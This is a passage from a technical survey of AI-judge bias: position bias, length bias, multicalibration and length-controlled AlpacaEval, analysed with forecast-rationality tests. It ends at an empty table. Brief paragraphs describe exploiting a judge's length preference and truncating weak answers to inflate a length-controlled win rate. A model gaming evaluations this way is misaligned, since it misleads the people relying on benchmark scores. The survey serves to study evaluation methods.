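Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a framework called Bridge that estimates many such gaps at once. It assumes that each answer has an unobserved human preference score Zʰ, which determines how likely humans are to give each rating. The judge has a corresponding score

Zˡ = β Zʰ + γ′X

where X contains features such as length and sentiment, and γ contains the extra weight that the judge gives to each. Nobody observes Zʰ, but one can solve the equation for it and fit the result to human labels. With yes/no labels, Zˡ is the log-odds of the judge's stated probability, and the model becomes

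logit P(Y = 1) = a + (1/β) logit(f) − (γ/β)′X

This is logistic recalibration with features added. Although the paper does not present it this way, Bridge can serve as a test of rationality, because a rational judge has a = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0. The signs are opposite to those in the error regression, so a positive γ means the judge values the feature more than humans do.

The judge's probabilities are either those the model assigns to each possible verdict or the frequency of each verdict in 50 samples. The researchers applied Bridge to six judges, using 2,780 BigGen Bench answers that humans had rated from 1 to 5 and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between chatbots' answers. The length coefficient was negative for all six judges on both datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also valued creative, engaging answers less than humans did and valued bold text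 more.

Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that judges favour brevity relative to humans. Noisy judges could also produce the same sign if humans like longer answers, because Bridge holds the judge's score constant and has no noise term in the equation for Zˡ. The paper's simulation of a misspecified model makes the relationship curved but adds no noise to Zˡ, so it does not address this problem.

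The size of a coefficient also depends on how extreme the judge's probabilities are. On Chatbot Arena, the length coefficient is −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano and −0.54 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-nano's coefficients for creativity and bold text are also three to four times as large as GPT-4.1's, so much of the difference may come from β. Dividing γ by β puts the judges on a common human scale.

The researchers also planted biases to see whether Bridge would find them. In one experiment, they subtracted a formatting feature directly from the judge's score, and the estimate moved by exactly −1, as it must algebraically. In a harder experiment, they told GPT-4o mini to give lower scores to answers with a particular kind of formatting. When the target was headers, the coefficient on headers was −1.01 with a standard error of 0.71, while the coefficient on lists was −3.06 with a standard error of 0.35. The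 largest coefficient therefore did not identify the targeted feature, perhaps because the instruction also changed how the judge treated lists.

### Testing many features

Testing many features produces false positives. If 37 irrelevant features are each tested at the 5 per cent level, nearly two will look significant on average. Bridge started with 47 features and merged those that were highly correlated, which left 37 for Chatbot Arena. Maia Polo and colleagues then adjusted the p-values with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, even when the tests are correlated. For GPT-4.1 on Chatbot Arena, the adjustment reduced the number of features significant at the 10 per cent level from seven to three.

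Tests on small samples also miss real gaps. The researchers repeated the analysis on parts of the data, without the adjustment, and treated the full-data results as correct. With a tenth of the BigGen Bench data, fewer than 300 answers, the tests found only 14 per cent of the gaps, and a third of the gaps they reported were false. With half of the data, they found 60 per cent of the gaps, and a tenth of those reported were false. On Chatbot Arena, the tests found 46 per cent of the gaps with half of the data, with 39 per cent false positives.

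A further check is to estimate the error regression on some prompts and predict the errors on others. If e is the actual error and ê the predicted one, the out-of-sample fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(e − ê)² / Σe²

A clearly positive value means the regression predicts errors better than the rational benchmark, which predicts an error of zero for every answer. The fit within the estimation sample is a poor guide, because 37 irrelevant features would explain about 12 per cent of the variation in 320 independent errors by chance. Even a pattern that holds on new prompts may disappear with new models or at a later date.

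### Biases that nobody listed

Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, call forecasts partially optimal if their errors cannot be predicted from a given part of the available information, and fully optimal if the errors cannot be predicted even from all of it. In practice, a test can check a judge only for partial optimality, because it cannot include everything the judge could have used, but later tests can use larger sets of information. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive* (2015) adds that an uninformed forecast can pass unless the tester has suitable variables. For example, the earlier program that gave every answer the average human rating fails only if the regression includes a variable that predicts human ratings.

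Wedgwood and colleagues searched for unlisted features automatically. They collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers that also had human preferences. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32 features from these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes each input with a few features from a larger set.

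GPT-5.1 described each feature from its five strongest examples. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then applied each description to 100 other examples. After a correction for multiple testing, 18 of the 32 descriptions matched their features. One feature, which few people would have listed in advance, contrasted concrete structures and measurable processes with flexibility and uncertainty. All three judges favoured the concrete answers, while humans favoured the flexible ones.

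The method still leaves much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the 32 features predicted the judges' choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a network trained on the verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had a description that proved reliable. The results for legal advice are doubtful because GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30 per cent of pairs in the two specialist datasets, less than chance, so the Reddit labels may measure something other than answer quality.

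*BiasScope* (2026) uses language models to propose and test possible biases, and it found new ones across several model families. Both approaches produce candidate biases to test in the error regression, which must be run on fresh labelled answers because the search has already used the old ones.

### Multicalibration

A linear regression can also miss errors in a feature that is on the list. In another constructed example, a judge gives its own answers scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 equally often, and it makes no predictable errors on other models' answers:

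| Judge score for own answers | Human approval rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | −0.05 |

The judge is wrong at all three levels, but its errors average zero and have no linear trend, so the coefficients on "own" and on its interaction with the score are both zero.

Multicalibration rules this out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it as a fairness condition for predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A weak condition requires predictions to be right on average within a group. Calibration within the group requires them to be right at each predicted value. Multicalibration requires this for every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. In the notation for judges, it is

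E[Y − f | g = 1, f = v] = 0 for every group g in the collection and every score level v

where g is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the rest. In practice, one groups scores into bands and allows a small tolerance α:

|E[Y − f | g = 1, f in band]| ≤ α

Exact multicalibration follows from the rationality condition, E[Y − f | I] = 0, whenever the information set I determines which items belong to each group. The two conditions are equivalent if the collection contains every group that can be identified from the information in I. With a single group containing all items, multicalibration requires only that scores be right on average at every score level. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression tests this requirement by fitting a straight line. Dimitriadis and Puke describe regressions of forecast errors on observable information as tests of necessary conditions for calibration.

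Diebold and Lopez suggest making the regression more demanding by adding powers of the forecast. A squared score interacted with "own" would detect the pattern in the table. A more general solution replaces the linear terms with a marker for each combination of group and score band. Jointly testing whether all the markers' coefficients are zero then tests for multicalibration across those groups and bands.

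That flexibility requires many labels. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* distinguishes two positions, three length relations and four combinations of model family, which make 24 groups. Splitting each group into ten score bands gives 240 cells, so a labelled sample of 1,000 comparisons would average about four per cell. Testing position, length and family separately requires only nine overlapping groups and 90 larger cells, but it misses a bias confined to a combination such as long answers from the judge's own family.

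For the related task of learning multicalibrated predictions, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of labels needed that grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The bound is far more sensitive to the tolerance α, and halving α multiplies it by about 45. Their procedure repeatedly finds a group and score level with a large error and adjusts those predictions. Each adjustment moves items to new score levels, so later checks depend on earlier results from the same data. The procedure therefore needs special methods to avoid corrections that fit only the sample.

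Multicalibration can also reduce some biases that nobody listed. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* analyses a correction based on embeddings of the answers, without markers for the groups. Its bound on the bias remaining in a group includes the product of two quantities, the part of the judge's error that the embedding fails to capture and the part of group membership that it fails to capture. An unlisted bias can therefore shrink even if the embedding does not identify the group, provided it captures the pattern of errors. The paper proves that this product cannot in general be removed from the bound. Adding an explicit marker for the group makes the product zero, so known biases such as position and length should still have their own markers.

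## Position bias and the order-swap test

An evaluator can easily swap the order in which a judge sees two answers, and needs no human labels to test whether the swap changes the judge's score. A rational judge's score should stay the same, because the order gives no information about the answers' quality. Economists can run a related test on forecasters before the outcome is known.

### Revisions of a rational forecast

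A forecaster may predict the same event several times, for example by predicting December's oil price in January, February and March. If each forecast fₜ is the average outcome given the information Iₜ available at the time, then

E[fₜ − fₜ₋₁ | Iₜ₋₁] = 0

A forecaster who expects to raise the forecast next month should raise it now. Past revisions are part of what the forecaster knows, so they should not predict the next revision either. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called this property weak efficiency and tested it on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, so one upward revision tended to follow another. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had concluded that forecasters absorb news slowly. The pattern was also consistent with forecasters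 being reluctant to make large, sudden changes.

### The order-swap test

Swapping two answers is like a revision without news. Let f(A first) and f(A second) be the judge's stated probability that humans prefer answer A in each order. If the evaluator picks the order at random and the human label does not depend on it, then E[Y | texts, order] = E[Y | texts]. The rationality condition therefore requires

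f(A first) = f(A second)

This derivation extends Nordhaus's idea to a case he did not study. It requires a judge's revisions to be zero for every pair, which is stricter than his condition that an economist's revisions average zero.

Both assumptions can fail. RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, puts the better answer first in every pair, so a forecaster who knew this would be right to favour the first slot. Norman and colleagues therefore randomised the order. Human graders may also have a position bias, so they should see the answers in random order or in both orders.

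In a constructed example, a judge gives A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, a swing of 0.20. If coming first helps both answers equally, the two scores are q + b and q − b, where q is the judge's preference for A and b is the position effect. Solving gives q = 0.60 and b = 0.10, half of the swing. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra for verdicts on a five-step scale.

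### The average score for the first slot

A second test needs the judge to see each pair in only one order. When a coin flip decides that order, the answer that humans prefer is in the first slot half of the time. The average human label for the first slot is therefore one half by design, and an unbiased judge's average score for that slot must also be one half. In the constructed example, A scores 0.70 in the first slot and B, after the swap, scores 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, so the average is 0.60, or one half plus b. A tie should count as half a win, because otherwise a judge that declares many ties will seem to favour the second slot.

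For the same number of judgments, showing each pair in both orders estimates position bias more precisely than showing each pair once. Suppose a judge picks the first slot both times in 15 per cent of pairs, the second slot both times in 5 per cent, and the same answer in both orders in the rest. Overall, it picks the first slot 55 per cent of the time. With 400 different pairs, each shown once in a random order, the standard error is 2.5 points and the result is 2.0 standard errors from an even split. With 200 pairs shown in both orders, differences in quality cancel within each pair, so the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the result is 3.2 standard errors from an even split.

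Position effects of opposite sign can also cancel out in the average. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies, swapping the order changed a model's choice in 8.8 per cent of pairs in one study and 8.5 per cent in another. The model favoured the second slot by an average of 3.6 points in the first study, but the average effect in the other was only 0.3 points.

### Position bias and run-to-run noise

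A judge may also change its verdict when nothing about the input changes. Repeating the same order measures this noise. Suppose a judge that gives bare choices picks A with probability p₁ when A is first and p₂ when A is second, independently each time. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂), depending on the order. Subtracting the average of these two from the first expression leaves

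swap disagreement − repeat disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a judge prefers answer A with probability 0.70 in one order and 0.50 in the other. Its verdicts will disagree 50 per cent of the time when the order is swapped, and 46 per cent of the time, on average, when the same order is repeated. The gap is only 0.04, the square of the 0.20 difference between the two probabilities. The disagreement rate under swapping is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for repeated runs.

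In *JEV versus LLMs*, repeating 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6 per cent of the time, so noise explains little of that model's flip rate. By contrast, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that for two of three closed models, reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed answers about as often as asking the same question again.

A very high flip rate is evidence of position bias even without repeats. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Judges Matters* that independent noise around a stable preference can reverse at most half of the pairs, since 2p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.5, where p is the probability of picking a given answer in either order. They tested four families of open models from 2024. Gemma 2 reversed 78.8 per cent of pairs, the rate expected from a judge that ignores the content and picks the first slot 88 per cent of the time.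 Yi 1.5 reversed 53.4 per cent, too close to the limit to be clear evidence from 1,164 pairs. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were below the limit, so their flips could be noise or a milder position bias.

If a judge can also declare a tie, noise can produce disagreement in up to two thirds of pairs. Llama 3 8B exceeded that limit in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), giving inconsistent verdicts on 76.2 per cent of 1,120 pairs.

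### Measurements on current judges

Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, in both orders, using the setting that minimises randomness. Qwen 3 8B had near-perfect repeat consistency but the worst position bias in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also consistent but biased. It scored 0.988 for repeat consistency, but its first-slot win rate was 12.5 points from an even split. That gap was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2.

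Ties may account for part of these gaps. If a judge never declares a tie, its first-slot win rate can differ from one half by at most half its flip rate. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 5.7 points and a flip rate of 7.7 per cent, so ties or differences between the samples used to calculate the two figures must have contributed.

Flip rates were higher on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. The median across 16 judges was 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose to 25.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, with lower flip rates on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

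Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning models as almost immune to position bias, but its tasks were multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) found large order effects in reasoning models on a harder judging task. Each of their 1,858 pairs contained an experimental design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound design in about 66 per cent of presentations, but in both orders for only 43 per cent of pairs, so it must have been right in just one order for about 2 × (66 − 43) = 46 per cent of pairs. The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were right in just one order for roughly one pair in six.

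These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary pairs, because the researchers removed pairs that some models solved in both orders. They also ran each order only once, so some flips are noise. But when a model solved a pair in only one order, it was often the order with the sound design first, which noise would not explain. Even on pairs they solved in both orders, several models stated lower confidence and reasoned for longer when the sound design came second.

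The direction of the bias varies too. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most judges favoured the first slot. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares versions of answers containing advertisements, most of the eight judges favoured the second. Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first, and only GPT-5.4 had no detectable positional bias in either condition.

A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, it picked the same slot in both orders for 795 pairs, and that slot was the second in 794 of them. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second slot there, in 273 of 300 such pairs, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the answer it was shown first won on 21 of 29 questions.

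### Comparing an answer with itself

Another label-free test is to show a judge two copies of the same answer, since only position can explain a preference. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran this test on 50 pairs and concluded that position bias is now negligible. For each of the five judges, the shares of verdicts for the two slots differed by at most 4 percentage points.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a judge has no position bias, because the judge can recognise that the answers are identical. Gondara and colleagues ran about 4,000 comparisons of identical answers per judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash declared a tie in 95.8 per cent of them and Qwen3.5-9B in 99.6 per cent. But when the researchers swapped the order of 500 ordinary pairs, both judges favoured the second slot, by 0.33 on a scale from −2 to 2. Failing the test is more informative. Nvidia's Nemotron declared a tie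 in only 42.3 per cent of the identical pairs and mostly favoured the first slot in the rest. It also favoured the first slot on ordinary pairs.

### What averaging both orders removes

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the two scores for A. If the position effect is equal for both answers, it cancels exactly, since (q + b + q − b)/2 = q. If each pair is judged in only one order, the effect can accumulate across comparisons. Gondara and colleagues also ran a tournament that compared every pair once, always with the earlier-listed answer first. Among four answers, Nemotron selected the first-listed one 67.5 per cent of the time and DeepSeek selected the last-listed one 44.6 per cent of the time, whereas chance would give 25 per cent.

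If the position effect depends on an answer's length, averaging the two orders removes only part of it. Suppose the judge's preference for A would be 0.54 without position bias. A is long and gains 0.16 from coming first, while B is short and gains 0.04. The judge gives A 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70 in the first slot and 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.50 in the second. The average is 0.60, which overstates the preference for A by 0.06. The earlier example, with an equal effect of 0.10, has the same scores, so the two cases cannot be distinguished by the swap alone. An error regression with a term for position times length can detect the interaction, but it requires human labels.

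*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) cites earlier work that found position bias strongest when the two answers were nearly tied. A position effect that is constant in log-odds produces this pattern. In the constructed example, moving A from second to first place raises its log-odds by 0.85. For an answer that the judge would favour with a probability of about 0.95, the same increase raises the probability only from 0.93 to 0.97. Testing a judge on easy pairs will therefore understate its bias on close ones.

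When a judge gives only choices, averaging over the two orders produces a tie whenever its choice flips. Soumik found that averaging raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with humans on MT-Bench from 63.5 to 68.2 per cent. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, averaging cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4 to 62.3 per cent. This is partly because LLMBar's scoring counts a tie as wrong. If ties created by a flip earned half credit, accuracy would equal the average over the two orders.

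Scoring each answer separately avoids the effect of answer order, but it made every model that Ebadian and colleagues tested less accurate, by 4 to 19 points. The order of the options in a scoring rubric can also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some judges favour a rating because of its place in the list. In 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly those with strongly biased judges, ten judgments with balanced orderings of the list agreed better with humans than ten with a fixed ordering. The other four comparisons were inconclusive.

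Averaging over both orders does not remove biases that are the same in each. In Soumik's tests, where a score of 1 means a judge always chose formatted text over plain prose, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68, and swapping the order changed the judges' scores by at most 0.06. Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders and still found that judges gave answers from their own model family 6.7 points more support than answers from other families.

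### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders and on every repeat. When the order is random, it picks the first answer half the time. If humans prefer the longer answer in 60 per cent of pairs, the judge is still wrong in the other 40 per cent.

Real judges can also combine low position bias with poor agreement with humans. In Norman and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini was only 1.3 points from an even split, but it had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with humans on MT-Bench of all 21 judges, a kappa of 0.376. Qwen 3 8B, which had the worst position bias, had a higher kappa, 0.406.

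### Predictable changes of belief

The Martingale Score is closer to Nordhaus's original test because it follows a belief as it changes. It is the coefficient from a regression of a model's change in belief on its starting belief. In tests of models reasoning step by step, He and colleagues found a positive coefficient in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task, so higher starting beliefs predicted more upward movement. For decisions on whether to accept a paper, the coefficient averaged 0.086, so a starting belief 10 points higher predicted a change about 0.9 points higher per reasoning step.

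GPT-4o inferred these beliefs from the text of the reasoning. The change equals the final belief minus the starting belief, so random errors in its estimates of the starting belief would push the coefficient down and cannot explain the positive results. A systematic error could explain them, for example if GPT-4o overestimated the certainty the model expressed in later passages.

The researchers also found that, on forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate probabilities. They could not show the same for paper acceptance, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

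An evaluator could run this regression on a judge by recording its stated preference before and after it reasons. Adding a variable for which answer was shown first would test whether position predicts the change in preference. But a judge that never revises its initial preference would pass this test, even if that preference depended entirely on the order.

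## Length bias and the human preference for longer answers

Swapping the order of two answers leaves their content unchanged, so if the swap changes a judge's score, the judge has made an error. Length bias is harder to identify because a longer answer often contains something the shorter one lacks. A judge may score longer answers higher because of their extra content, because humans also prefer longer answers, or because it gives length more weight than humans do, and only the third is length bias.

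### Why a preference for length may be justified

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a model's win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length, and the amount of information, which depends on length. In the paper's experiments, length affected verdicts through the amount of information. Soumik found a similar sensitivity to content after cutting 25 full answers to about 40 per cent of their length. Five judges correctly preferred the complete version in 88 to 100 per cent of cases.

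People favour longer answers too. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), visitors compared chatbots that AI agents had trained, and the longer answer won 72 per cent of the votes that had a winner. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) held the prompt, model and position constant and found that an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for a similar increase in lists and headings. Neither result shows whether people liked the length itself or other qualities of the longer answers.

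### Length bias as a difference between two responses

In a constructed example, two models each write the longer answer in half of the pairs, so a difference in quality between the models can't create a preference for length. Humans choose the longer answer in 58 per cent of pairs and the judge chooses it in 70 per cent. The judge is 20 points away from an even split, but its length bias is only 12 points, because humans account for the other 8. Among 100 such pairs, the verdicts might be:

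| | Judge picks longer | Judge picks shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pick longer | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| Humans pick shorter | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The bias is also the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, 21 − 9 = 12. An unbiased judge can often disagree with humans, as long as its errors favour the longer answer as often as the shorter one. With 400 independent pairs in these proportions, the standard error is √((0.30 − 0.12²)/400) = 0.027, so the bias is 4.5 standard errors from zero.

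*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports that GPT-4o disagreed with humans on 419 pairs. In 248 of them, GPT-4o chose the longer answer and humans chose the shorter. If the reverse was true in the other 171, the split is 3.8 standard errors from even. The size of the bias in points also depends on how many pairs GPT-4o and the humans agreed on.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias differently, as the judge's accuracy when humans prefer the longer answer minus its accuracy when they prefer the shorter one. In the constructed example, that is 49/58 − 21/42, or 34 points. But this measure can be positive for a judge that chooses the longer answer exactly as often as humans do. For example, if the 30 disagreements were split 15 to 15, the two accuracies would be 74 and 64 per cent, a gap of 10 points. A judge with 70 per cent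 accuracy in both cases would score zero but choose the longer answer in only 53 per cent of pairs, 5 points below the human rate. Because the measure groups pairs by the human verdict, it has the same weakness as a regression of judge scores on human labels.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction for length is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge gave a probability that the evaluated model's answer was better, and the average probability was the model's win rate. The length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length.

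They first fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model m, the baseline 0 and instruction x, it is

logit P(judge prefers m) = (θₘ − θ₀) + φₘ tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψₘ − ψ₀)γₓ

The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the second term, ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function reduces the effect of each additional unit of length. It equals 0.76 when m's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer, and it never exceeds 1. The third term accounts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline, such as coding tasks.

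They estimated the instruction difficulties γₓ from all models together, then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore leaves the old scores unchanged.

The second step is to set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic((θₘ − θ₀) + (ψₘ − ψ₀)γₓ)

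The result still has two properties of a win rate. A model scores 50 per cent against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30 per cent into 70 per cent.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Asking the baseline model to be concise gave it a raw win rate of 22.9 per cent against its own standard answers, and asking it for as much detail as possible gave it 64.3 per cent. The correction narrowed this range to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard.

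The correction also brought the leaderboard closer to human rankings. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test of the increase gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

### The assumption that the right length effect is zero

The regression uses only the judge's verdicts, so it can estimate how strongly the judge responds to length but not how strongly humans do. Setting the length term to zero therefore assumes that the judge should not respond to length.

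Suppose that in the constructed example one model always writes the longer answer and the two are otherwise equally strong. Humans give that model a win rate of 58 per cent and the judge gives it 70. If the regression estimates the length effect correctly, the controlled win rate is 50 per cent, so the correction turns a 12-point overestimate of the human figure into an 8-point underestimate. To match humans, the length term would have to fall from 0.85 (the log-odds of 70 per cent) to 0.32 (the log-odds of 58 per cent), and finding the second number requires human labels.

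Here the overshoot is smaller than the original error. In general, removing the whole length effect brings the judge closer to humans only if the human preference for length is less than half of the judge's, measured in points from an even split. The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena suggests that removing the effect helped on that set of models. It doesn't show that zero was the best length effect to use, since Dubois and colleagues did not estimate the human one and try that instead.

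Maia Polo and colleagues argue that judges should be corrected relative to human preferences, because removing the effect of a feature that humans and judges both value can widen the gap between them. Their finding that judges undervalue length also held for GPT-4 Turbo, the main AlpacaEval judge. They suggest that their result conflicts with that of Dubois and colleagues because they compared verdicts on individual answers, while Dubois and colleagues compared rankings of whole models. As discussed earlier, noise in the judges' scores could also make judges appear to undervalue length.

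Length neutrality has a good defence that doesn't depend on human taste. The original AlpacaEval left length uncontrolled because its designers had found similar biases in humans. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to make their models' answers longer. The models that lost the most places after the length correction were open models trained with reinforcement learning on preferences, which is consistent with their having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers. A feature can predict human approval well until developers start to optimise for it. Leaderboard designers may also want to measure what a model can do at a given length and let users decide how much they want to read.

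Length control creates a new way to cheat, though. A developer can cut an answer to a few characters wherever the model does badly and leave its best answers intact. The regression then attributes the losses to short length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers this way, the raw win rate was 3.7 per cent, and the correction raised it to 25.9 per cent. Penalising large length coefficients reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the raw figure.

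### Length and style controls on human leaderboards

Leaderboards based on human votes now use similar controls, even though no AI judge is involved. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added length and counts of headers, bold text and lists to the regression that turns votes into ratings. In simplified notation, the model is

logit P(A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + γ′z

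Each entry of z is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, (A − B)/(A + B), which is then standardised for the regression. For answers of 300 and 100 tokens, the length entry before standardising is 200/400 = 0.5, the same as for answers of 600 and 200 tokens. The controlled rating is a model's strength when the two answers do not differ in style. It has been the default on the site, now called Arena, since May 2025. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, describes controls for length, formatting and loading time in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

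Arena published a length coefficient of 0.249 in 2024. At that value, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56 per cent of the time between two equally strong models with the same formatting. Huang and colleagues estimated 0.169 in the first round of their experiment and 0.394 in the second, which correspond to 54 and 60 per cent, although the first estimate was not statistically different from zero. The raw 72 per cent also came from the first round, and much of it probably reflects stronger models and heavier formatting, which often accompany longer answers.

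These controls can change who wins. In the first round, Nvidia's own version of the model was rated 1,182 and the best version trained by an AI agent was rated 1,161. With style control, the ratings were 1,095 and 1,094. Visitors tended to prefer Nvidia's version, but in the regression, style accounts for almost all of its lead.

Whether it should do so is partly a choice. Arena acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly open to interpretation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the same method to votes from the French site Compar:IA, warns against reading the remaining rating as pure skill.

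The choice also determines what counts as an error by an AI judge. If the target is the votes people cast, the judge in the constructed example has a length bias of 12 points. If the target is a length-neutral verdict, the judge's bias is 20 points and the human voters' bias is 8. An evaluator should choose the target before correcting the judge. Using human taste as the standard, as the 12-point figure does, has its own problems.

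### Recent measurements

Several recent studies measure how length affects the judge's verdicts but not how it affects human ones. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the verdicts of 21 judges. Every correlation was below 0.011, and they concluded that bias towards length had become small. With 2,391 pairs, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.02, so none of them is distinguishable from zero. But a judge whose verdicts don't depend on length is unbiased only if human verdicts don't depend on it either. If the human graders favoured the longer answers on the same pairs, these judges gave length too little weight.

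Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, using GPT-4's older verdicts on MT-Bench. In a model that also adjusts for position and for GPT-4's preference for OpenAI's models, the length coefficient was 0.163, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.058 to 0.268. They call this a bias, which again assumes that the right value is zero. Arena's coefficient for human voters is larger, at 0.249. The two coefficients come from different answers and scale length differently, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. But human voters also favour longer answers, so a positive coefficient is weak evidence that a judge is biased.

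Studies that compare AI judges with humans usually find a smaller length bias than the raw figures suggest. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken conversation, reports a 17.3 per cent preference for longer responses among AI judges and a 12.9 per cent preference among humans. The bias as defined here is the difference, 4.4 points, or about a quarter of the judges' raw preference. Removing the judges' entire preference for longer responses would leave them 12.9 points below the human figure, nearly three times as far from it as before.

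Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found what looks like a much larger gap. Human raters and three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how verbose 25 models' answers were. Across the models, the judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the average number of words per answer, while the human ratings correlated at 0.44.

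Part of this gap comes from noise in the human ratings. Their reliability, the share of their variation that reflects real differences between models, was only 0.31, so even a perfect measure of what the raters were trying to assess would be expected to correlate with their ratings at no more than √0.31 = 0.56. Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.79, which is much closer to the judges' figure. With only 25 models, the 95 per cent interval for the human correlation was also wide, from 0.08 to 0.73. The result suggests that judges rely heavily on word count when they assess verbosity. It does not show that they reward longer answers, because the ratings measured verbosity rather than quality.

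### What controlled rewriting adds

The error regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of an extra example or correct step that no variable records. In controlled rewriting, researchers change an answer's length while trying to keep the content the same, then ask both the judge and humans to compare the two versions. The difference between how often the judge and humans choose the longer version estimates how much added length itself causes the judge to depart from humans.

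The two methods can give different results. In another constructed example, humans and a judge each choose the longer answer in 58 per cent of ordinary pairs, because longer answers usually contain more information. An error regression finds no length bias. The researchers then pad some answers without adding information. Humans choose the padded version 35 per cent of the time, and the judge 65 per cent. The judge needs no correction for length on ordinary answers, but a developer could exploit its 30-point bias towards padding.

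Soumik ran the judge's half of such an experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
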